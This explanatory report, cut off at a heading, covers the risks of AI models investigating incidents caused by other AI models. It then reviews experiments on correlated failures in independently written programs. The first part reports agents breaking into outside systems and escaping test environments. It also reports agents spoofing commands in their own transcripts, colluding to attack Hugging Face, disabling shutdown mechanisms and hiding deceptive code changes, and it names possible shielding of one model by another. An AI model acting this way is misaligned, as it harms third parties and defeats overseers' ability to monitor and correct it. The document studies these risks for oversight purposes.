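# Risks of relying on AI systems to investigate incidents caused by AI systems

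## What does an AI system do when it investigates another AI system?

An AI investigator is a language model that searches the records of an incident involving another AI system and explains what happened. Developers and independent evaluators relied heavily on them in 2026, after several models broke into real computer systems during tests. Their work is "AI forensics" in both senses of the term. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the term usually means using AI to help with ordinary digital evidence, but they use it to mean investigating AI systems themselves.

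People use AI systems for this work mainly because of its volume. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, after its Claude models broke into outside systems, it searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. A person reading one record a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 4,000 years to read them all, and 77 years to read just the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, so Anthropic had Claude read those. Claude belongs to the same family as the models under investigation, so it might have the same blind spots.

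### The terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and is then trained further by its developer to follow instructions. An agent is a language model with tools. Software runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it and repeats, sometimes for many hours. A transcript is the stored record of such a run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. It reads like an explanation of the action that follows, but something else may have caused the action.

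Models also review each other's work outside investigations. A monitor is a model or simpler program that reads another model's activity and flags what looks harmful. A grader scores or labels another model's output, such as whether an agent went ahead with an attack. Two models share lineage if they have the same developer, base model (the network before its final training), or training data, or if one was trained on the other's outputs.

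An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or took an unauthorised action that could have caused it. Many of the cases developers now investigate did little damage. In one, described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use "incident" only for actual harm and call a near miss a "hazard", but their method covers both.

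An investigation has five stages: noticing the incident, finding every related case, reconstructing the sequence of actions, explaining the cause, and recommending changes. People can assign any of these stages to a model.

### Noticing the incident

As a monitor, the investigating model reads another system's transcripts, either live or afterwards, and flags runs that deserve a closer look. Network and system logs also help identify these runs, and they record traffic and commands independently of what the agent writes about itself.

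Network monitoring caught one serious incident in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert came on 28 July and the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran.

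An investigation can start only after someone notices the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before July 2026 the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. False alarms are also a problem, because each one uses up labour that a real incident will need.

### Finding every related case

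Once someone knows of one incident, the investigator looks for others like it. It goes through a large number of transcripts and sorts them by whether each run shows the same behaviour. At AISI, a search that began with one malicious proposal found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

When a search misses a case, the victim is not told, and whoever later explains the cause works from a skewed set of examples. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026. In August, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them.

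Investigators can estimate how much they have missed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this when it studied a much larger incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

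### Reconstructing the sequence of actions

The investigator then has to work out who did what, and in what order, by comparing the transcripts with logs and with each other. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR built a method to estimate when each action happened and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces.

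In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately spoofed commands, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the spoofing METR found was small in scale and easy to spot. Still, an investigator can't treat a transcript as a neutral record if the model under investigation helped produce it.

Other evidence exists only briefly, including activations (the numbers a network computes while it produces text) and the exact text the model is processing at a given moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that developers rarely store either.

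An investigator that gets the order of events wrong tends to misplace the blame. Suppose one agent posts a stolen password and another agent breaks into the same system. If the second agent read the post before the break-in, the two were working together, but if it read the post afterwards, it acted alone, and isolating the agents from each other would not have prevented the break-in.

### Explaining the cause

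Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The paper then matches each kind of record to the causes it can help to test. A user's instructions help to test only contextual factors, and a developer's change logs only system factors. The chain of thought is one of the few records that help to test all three, so the investigator depends on it most, but it does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

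An investigator often needs to determine whether the model made a mistake or knowingly acted against its users' intent, which researchers call misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around the filter.

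The same post collects ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found a benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

That experiment is a small version of the usual test for a cause, in which the investigator changes one thing in the transcript, reruns the model from that point and has a grader count how often the action recurs. The test only works if someone saved enough of the original run, including the files the agent was working on. Developers can also examine the model's activations with tools that translate them into words, although Anthropic warns that the translations sometimes contain fabrications.

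Investigators can also be too charitable. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, relying on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September.

### Recommending changes

In the last stage, the investigator proposes a remedy for the identified cause. It works from the findings of the earlier stages and the system's documentation, so any errors in them carry over into its work.

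Whether a fix works depends on what caused the incident, as one of Anthropic's changes shows. In the July cases, the instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it reached were real. The company now asks outside evaluators to phrase such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. If the false statement was the main cause, that is an easy and sensible fix. If Claude would have explained away any evidence that kept it from finishing the task, new wording won't do much, and a developer who thinks the problem is solved will stop investigating. Besides changing the wording, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs.

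### The case for AI investigators

The obvious argument for using AI to investigate another AI system is speed. METR's team of three had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) Reading one million tokens at an ordinary speed takes around fifty hours. The team used large groups of agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. METR judged that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

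Coverage matters as much, because people who are short of time read only a sample of runs, and samples often miss rare events. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, someone who reads 500 runs has about a 5% chance of seeing even one such case.

A grader can also ask the same question, in the same words, about every transcript. This consistency makes even a badly calibrated grader useful for comparisons. If it overcounts by a similar amount whether or not a transcript contains some clue, the difference between the two counts is still informative. Anthropic therefore has the most confidence in results that compare a grader's output across conditions, and advises more caution about absolute rates.

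Human reviewers are scarce, and they also make mistakes. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were checking the practice tasks its models train on. Faulty tasks began to arrive faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and those faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

METR criticized its own AI investigators. One missed a large amount of data when it made an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believed that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. That is probably right, but nobody has enough time to investigate an incident of this size by hand. Without AI investigators, people would usually review only a small sample or not investigate.

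### Shared error, persuasion and shielding

An AI investigator's ordinary errors would be tolerable if they were random, because a second check would often catch what the first one missed. Errors that depend on the model under investigation are more worrying.

One risk is shared error, where the investigator makes the same mistake as the model it examines. This is easy to imagine when the two models are related. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR then used to read the transcripts. If both models learned in training to treat some shortcut as normal, the investigator will overlook it without intending to hide it. A second copy of the investigator may well overlook it too.

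An investigator can also be persuaded by the chain of thought it reads, even if it shares no training with the model that wrote it. METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the Claude model responsible for most of the actions in the AISI incident. In simulated reruns, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. Hiding the chain of thought from the investigator would remove this danger, but it would also remove some of the best evidence about the cause.

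An investigator shields another model when it recognises what that model did but reports something else. In case studies of models that act against their users' instructions, Anthropic gives protecting another model as an example of a motive, and lists mislabelling a transcript among the behaviours that developers should learn to measure. METR could not rule out shielding by Sol, which had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity that it knew to be out of bounds. METR thought that reading the transcripts might make Sol think of colluding. The team noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

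These risks are hard to tell apart from the outside. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, and it said the write-up may have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board, though this approval came from other agents. Sol may have had the same faulty idea of what counts as permission, been persuaded by the agent's reasoning, or been covering for the agent. METR had no specific evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose, but the write-up and the review are compatible with all three explanations.

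## What did the experiments on separately written programs find?

If one investigator might overlook something, an obvious precaution is to appoint a second and compare their findings. In the 1970s, engineers applied the same idea to software by having several people write the same program separately, hoping that a mistake in one version would show up as a disagreement with the others. Researchers later measured how often such versions failed together. The best-known measurement is in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which people were still arguing about years later.

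### The promise of independent failure

In N-version programming, N people or teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to each other. All N versions then run on the same input, and a short program called a voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority's answer. The work began at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975, according to *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986). L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis published the first feasibility study in 1978.

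Suppose each version of a program fails once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another will fail on it, so two given versions fail together once in a million runs (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A vote among three versions goes wrong when any two of them fail. There are three possible pairs, so this happens about three times in a million runs, which makes the vote over 300 times as reliable as a single version.

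Proponents concluded from this that the individual versions could be less reliable, since voting would make up for their errors. One suggestion was even to buy them by mail order from hobbyist programmers. Others wanted to simplify testing. Instead of working out the right answer to each test, a tester could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and assume they were correct whenever they agreed. Someone with two AI investigators will be tempted to trust their agreement in the same way, because nobody knows the right answer to an incident in advance either.

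By the mid-1980s, real systems relied on the method. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the results differed. These designs handle disagreement well, but they can't detect the error if both programs make the same mistake.

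Knight and Leveson suspected that separately written programs would fail together more often than independence would predict, because people tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary cases, even when they work alone. Earlier experiments had found some common faults, but none had tested whether versions failed independently. Two had treated agreement between versions as proof of correctness, so they could not have detected a shared error.

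### The launch interceptor experiment

Students in senior and graduate computer science classes wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, based on a problem from an aerospace company, reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results according to rules supplied with the input. Another research institute had already used the problem in an experiment with three versions and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students.

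The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and took questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them and hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

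Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They checked the answers against a 28th "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases in the earlier experiment. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a version failed if any result was wrong or if it crashed. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them represent about 20 years of service.

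The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct answers on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs in the million. But the failures bunched together, and more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
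| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To judge whether 1,255 is a lot, Knight and Leveson worked out what independent failures would have produced. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the failure rates of the versions. The probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each version, of the form P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail together. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs, this predicts about 126 shared failures, a tenth of the K = 1,255 that occurred. The test statistic

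z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result was 100.51.

The gap is even wider for groups of three or more versions. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs, but this happened on 704.

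Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so habits that students picked up from the same teachers do not explain the result. Versions 12 and 14, from California, both failed on all 71 inputs on which Virginia's version 7 failed. California's version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which Virginia's version 8 failed.

### What the shared faults were

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Some of the faults limited to one program were ordinary slips, such as typing y[i] where the formula needed y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Most of the shared faults were more obscure.

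One of the faults came from how programs compared angles. They had to use a routine that treats two numbers as equal if they match to six significant digits, but four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, because every angle between 0 and 180 degrees has a different cosine, but they can give different results after rounding, because the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. For example, 3.14109 and 3.14099 radians differ at six digits, but both of their cosines round to −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats the angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

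Another shared fault was a missing case. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 180 degrees, which puts that point in the middle, or zero, which puts it at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Because the rest of their code differed, one of these versions failed 231 times and another 37, but the first failed every time the second did.

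Knight and Leveson attributed the first fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. They did not blame the specification for either. Testing had missed both faults because they caused failures only on rare inputs.

In a fuller analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some versions tended to fail together even though their programmers had made apparently different mistakes. Certain inputs were special cases that caused trouble in several parts of the problem, so programmers could make mistakes in different parts and still fail on the same inputs. (The next section describes a mathematical model of this idea, in which some inputs are harder than others.) Similarly, two investigators can both miss an incident for reasons that look unrelated, and comparing their reasoning would not reveal a common flaw.

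*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a follow-up on the same programs, mapped the regions of inputs that triggered particular faults. In the two regions it showed in cross-section, every input inside the boundary made the program fail. One cross-section was more than a billion times larger than the other, so some faults would be far easier to trigger by chance.

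Experience did not protect programmers from shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, but still wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The experiment did not test whether different programming languages would have helped, since everyone used Pascal. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

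### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote it at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" that fell short of proper N-version programming. Joseph thought 200 inputs were far too few for the acceptance test. Avizienis and Lyu thought the task, which had a six-page specification, was too small to give the programs much room to differ. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

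Knight and Leveson had good answers to much of this criticism. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the earlier UCLA experiments, though they conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs for that experiment. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 inputs were only a check that each program was fit for the experiment. The short specification described what the program should do and left the method to the programmer. The 64-page specification in the critics' later experiment prescribed algorithms and variables, so the programs could differ less. All of the experiments had used students.

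The critics also said that their own results were different. They had produced six versions in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. The published UCLA papers did not test whether the failures were independent. The objection seems right, so the six-language study is weak evidence that using different languages prevents shared failures.

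Knight and Leveson's argument about testing was weaker. Kelly had suggested that shared faults survive mainly in versions that nobody has tested systematically, and they replied that no scientific data showed that any kind of testing affected such faults. Some evidence supports Kelly, however. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions with 61 distinct faults, of which under 12% were correlated. One or more of these appeared in as many as 14 components, but most were trivial and proper testing easily caught them. Only two were difficult, and both were caused by ambiguities in the specification.

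Much of the dispute was about claims that Knight and Leveson had not made. They concluded that the versions did not fail independently for the problem in their experiment. They said they did not know whether this would hold for other programs, and that their result did not mean N-version programming "does not work or should never be used". A system might still reach the required reliability with more versions, if its designers allowed for shared failures when calculating how many it needed. Knight and Leveson advised holding off on using the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. In the wording they quote in the reply, this advice applied where the reliability analysis had assumed independence.

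### The NASA programs

A larger experiment followed, and its team included people from both sides of the dispute, Knight and Kelly among them. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers at four universities had developed and certified.

The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four triangular faces of a solid block, and it must keep working when some sensors fail. The teams used a development method close to the critics' own, and their versions went through far more testing than the launch interceptor programs had. According to Knight and Leveson, the analysis led to the same conclusion as theirs.

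*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports on 20 separately written versions of a program, tested on 920,746 inputs. Exactly one version failed on 53,933 inputs, and two or more failed on 21,545, including six inputs on which eight versions failed. Two versions accounted for more than nine-tenths of the failures, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical program in the set.

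One shared fault shows how separate teams can overlook the same possibility. The program finds a bad sensor by comparing readings across the six edges where faces meet. If one face is faulty, the three comparisons that involve it can all fail. Five teams at three universities wrote code that could not handle four failed comparisons. Walker and Caglayan found that, in general, the teams that mishandled such cases had assumed those cases would never occur.

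The researchers also looked for a common misconception behind each pair of versions whose failures were linked. They found one for 14 pairs, but in another 17 the programmers had made conceptually unrelated errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Some of these errors took effect together when the sensors were badly misaligned or the tolerance for disagreement was tight. Two programs could also contain the same misconception without it ever making them fail together. Having the programmers work at different universities did not prevent either the shared misconceptions or the shared failures.

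### A more favourable result from Hong Kong

In 2002, 34 student teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote their own versions of the sensor program from NASA's experiment, this time in C and from a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compares the results of the two experiments. Lyu had earlier criticized the launch interceptor experiment.

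The teams made many of the same mistakes while developing the programs. Thirteen of the 34 got the same part of the display module wrong, although it was among the easiest parts and the specification described it clearly. Some mistakes had also occurred in the NASA experiment 17 years earlier, which used a different language and took place in a different country. Four teams in Hong Kong and 11 in the earlier experiment in the United States forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits.

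An acceptance test of about 1,200 inputs did remove most of them. Afterward, 30 of the 34 versions ran on 100,000 new inputs without failing. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input caused more than two to fail. If the four had failed independently, their failure rates would predict about 62 shared failures, so the overall number was no higher than chance would produce. But versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when chance predicts about eight. Version 34 was involved in all 57 shared failures, and its programmers had typed in an intermediate answer for one test case instead of computing it.

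This is good evidence that careful testing can make N-version programming work nearly as well as intended, at least on a problem whose specification earlier teams had helped to debug. But the evidence comes from only four faulty programs, and another four might have given quite different results.

Cai and colleagues estimate that a vote of three made the program 900 to 20,000 times more reliable, but a counting error makes this too high. They divide the 57 shared failures by the 5,984 possible trios. However, each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios, and when both versions fail, the vote fails in all 32. Counting all of these failures gives a gain of about 460 times, which is still excellent. Their figure for the NASA programs, 80 to 330 times, also needs correcting because it uses a failure rate of 6.9% for a single version, while the counts in Walker and Caglayan give a rate of about 0.5%.

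### How much a vote of three gains

The table compares all three experiments using their published counts. It gives failures per million inputs, averaged over every possible trio of versions. A vote fails when at least two of the three versions fail. The last column shows the result if the versions failed independently at the same rates.

| Counts from | One version | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
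|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | 1.1 |
| Walker and Caglayan (NASA) | 5,300 | 410 | 46 |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,390 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

On average, voting reduced failures in all three experiments. In the launch interceptor experiment, voting among three programs cut failures about 19-fold compared with a single program, which is a large improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the cut would have been more than 600-fold, so there were about 34 times as many failures as independence would predict. With voting, the NASA programs failed about nine times as often as independence would predict, and the Hong Kong programs failed no more often than it would predict.

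The averages hide some groups of three that are less reliable than their best member alone. Six of the launch interceptor versions never failed, so voting could not make them more reliable. If one of those six is grouped with two versions that share a fault, they will outvote it on the inputs where that fault gives them both the same wrong answer.

Nobody could have calculated these shortfalls from the failure rates of the individual versions. That requires measuring how often the versions fail together, which becomes impossible when failures are extremely rare. US aviation rules, for instance, allow a critical system in an airliner about one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at such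 low failure rates.

AI investigators make mistakes much more often than that, so measuring their shared errors takes far fewer trials. It still requires cases with known answers, which the gold program supplied for Knight and Leveson. Extra versions also cost much less to produce than they did then. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program. A later section examines whether those versions fail together.

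Knight and Leveson did not think more versions would be enough. They pointed out that hardware designers study how components fail together and then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. Knight and Leveson thought software might need an equivalent, and did not expect it to be simple.

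## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, the year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. In the model, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers share no teacher, habits or faulty specification. The same mathematics applies when one language model investigates another.

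### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the idea with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of trials. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is a clue that the conditions favour tails.

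In the model, programs correspond to the coins and inputs to the conditions. Writing a program is treated as drawing one at random from all the programs people might write to the same specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If 30% of programmers would write a program that fails on x, then θ(x) is 0.3.

Now draw two programs separately. On any single input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate, average this over the inputs that come up in use, writing E for the average:

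P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that come up are equally hard. This is very unlikely in real problems, so separately written programs should, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

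Two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five inputs. Every program handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. On the other four, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails (θ) ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected under independence. When one program fails, the other also fails almost two-thirds of the time.

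Writing better programs doesn't remove the problem, because even programs that rarely fail will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on only two inputs in 10,000, where at most a tenth of programmers would get any given input wrong. If failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When difficulty varies, it takes 17 programs to do as well.

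### What makes an input hard

Some inputs are hard because handling them correctly requires knowledge that many programmers lack, as with the geometry faults in the launch interceptor programs. AI systems have trouble with the geometry too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to a range of coding agents and found that failures clustered in two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle will contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

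Edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, are another source of difficulty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve language models on ordinary inputs and on edge cases. On ordinary inputs, the overlap between two programs' failures averaged 2.0 standard deviations above what independence predicts, and on edge cases it averaged 3.4. Part of that rise is an artefact, because there were about twice as many edge-case tests and the measure grows with the number of tests.

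The structure of the problem can also make unrelated mistakes cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs that combine several conditions with "or". The result is true if any condition is true, so a mistake in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Mistakes in different programs therefore show up on the same inputs. The launch interceptor problem has many such steps, and Bishop thinks it could be close to a worst case, which is a good reason not to apply Knight and Leveson's numbers to other problems.

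Something similar could happen in an investigation. If a transcript contains one obvious clue, such as an agent writing that it knows it is breaking the rules, an investigator can misread everything else and still reach the right verdict. Without that clue, the investigators' separate misreadings could lead them all to the wrong verdict on the same transcript.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

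Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

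The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If each input has at least one method that is certain to succeed on it, the programs never fail together.

Bishop reports a real case of negative correlation, from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a shutdown program for a nuclear reactor. Some faults in one program could only produce a wrong 1, while faults in the matching part of another could only produce a wrong 0, so these faults could never make both programs fail on the same input. Likewise, if one investigator's only mistakes are false accusations and another's only mistakes are clearing the guilty, at least one of them is always right, though someone still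 has to work out which when they disagree.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative correlation in a real project, but using different methods can help even without it. Suppose two programs from method A are as likely to fail together as two from method B. Then a mixed pair fails together no more often than either of those pairs, because E[θA θB] can't exceed the square root of E[θA²] × E[θB²]. This guarantee doesn't hold if one method is much worse than the other, since two programs from the better method may then fail together less often than the mixed pair.

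The model also covers people who look for mistakes, which is closer to what an investigator does. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000), θ is the probability that a method misses a particular fault. The data come from 63 computer science students who looked for eight faults planted in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven read the code and 36 ran tests. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

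| Who looks for the faults | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| One reader | 43% |
| One tester | 48% |
| Two testers | 31% |
| Two readers | 24% |
| One reader and one tester | 19% |

The paper calculates the figures for pairs from the students' individual results. Testers did worse than readers, but adding a tester to a reader still helps more than adding a second reader. The mixed pair does slightly better than independence predicts (21%), but that advantage comes entirely from one of the two programs, and 16 faults are too few to say how often it would recur.

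### A worked example with AI investigators

The numbers in this example are made up. A case is a situation in which an agent could do something wrong, such as finding a password it isn't authorised to use. An investigator fails on a case if it reads a transcript in which an agent did the wrong thing and sees no problem. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.8.

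On average, an investigator misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098, or 9.8% of cases. Two investigators drawn separately both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, or 6.4%. The second investigator therefore catches only about a third of the cases the first one missed. If their misses were independent, it would catch about nine-tenths of them, and both would miss only 0.96% of all cases.

Suppose the model under investigation takes the place of one of the two investigators, and does the wrong thing on the same cases with the same probabilities. The incidents are the cases on which the model failed, so hard cases make up 0.08 / 0.098 = 82% of incidents, although they are 10% of all cases. The remaining investigator therefore misses 0.064 / 0.098, or about 66%, of the incidents. If its developer had tested it on wrong actions planted in randomly chosen cases, it would have caught more than 90%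 of them.

Some incidents are discovered only after a monitor has read the transcript and flagged nothing. If the monitor also has the same difficulty function, these incidents are even harder, and the investigator misses 80% of them.

The result changes greatly if different cases are hard for the investigator. In the table, model A caused the incidents and model B investigates them. Each model's average failure rate stays at 9.8%, and only the overlap between their hard cases varies.

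| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | A and B both fail | B fails, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4% | 66% |
| Half | 3.4% | 35% |
| A tenth | 0.96% | 9.8% |
| None | 0.35% | 4% |

If a tenth of A's hard cases are also hard for B, the overlap is no more than expected by chance, and the models fail independently. If there is no overlap, B does better on A's incidents than on ordinary cases. Halving the overlap roughly halves B's misses, so even a partly different investigator is worth having. But even with the overlap halved, B still misses incidents more than three times as often as expected from its test score.

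More accurate models don't necessarily make a second opinion more useful. Suppose training removes every failure on the easy cases but none on the hard ones. The average miss rate falls from 9.8% to 8%, but the chance that a second investigator repeats the first one's miss rises from 66% to 80%.

Real programs have shown both trends. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) removed the least reliable launch interceptor programs one at a time. The advantage of voting among three programs fell from 19-fold to 7-fold when the worst four programs were removed, then rose to 47-fold when the worst nine were removed. In the NASA data, voting tended to help less when the individual programs were more reliable.

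### Counting any flag or taking a majority

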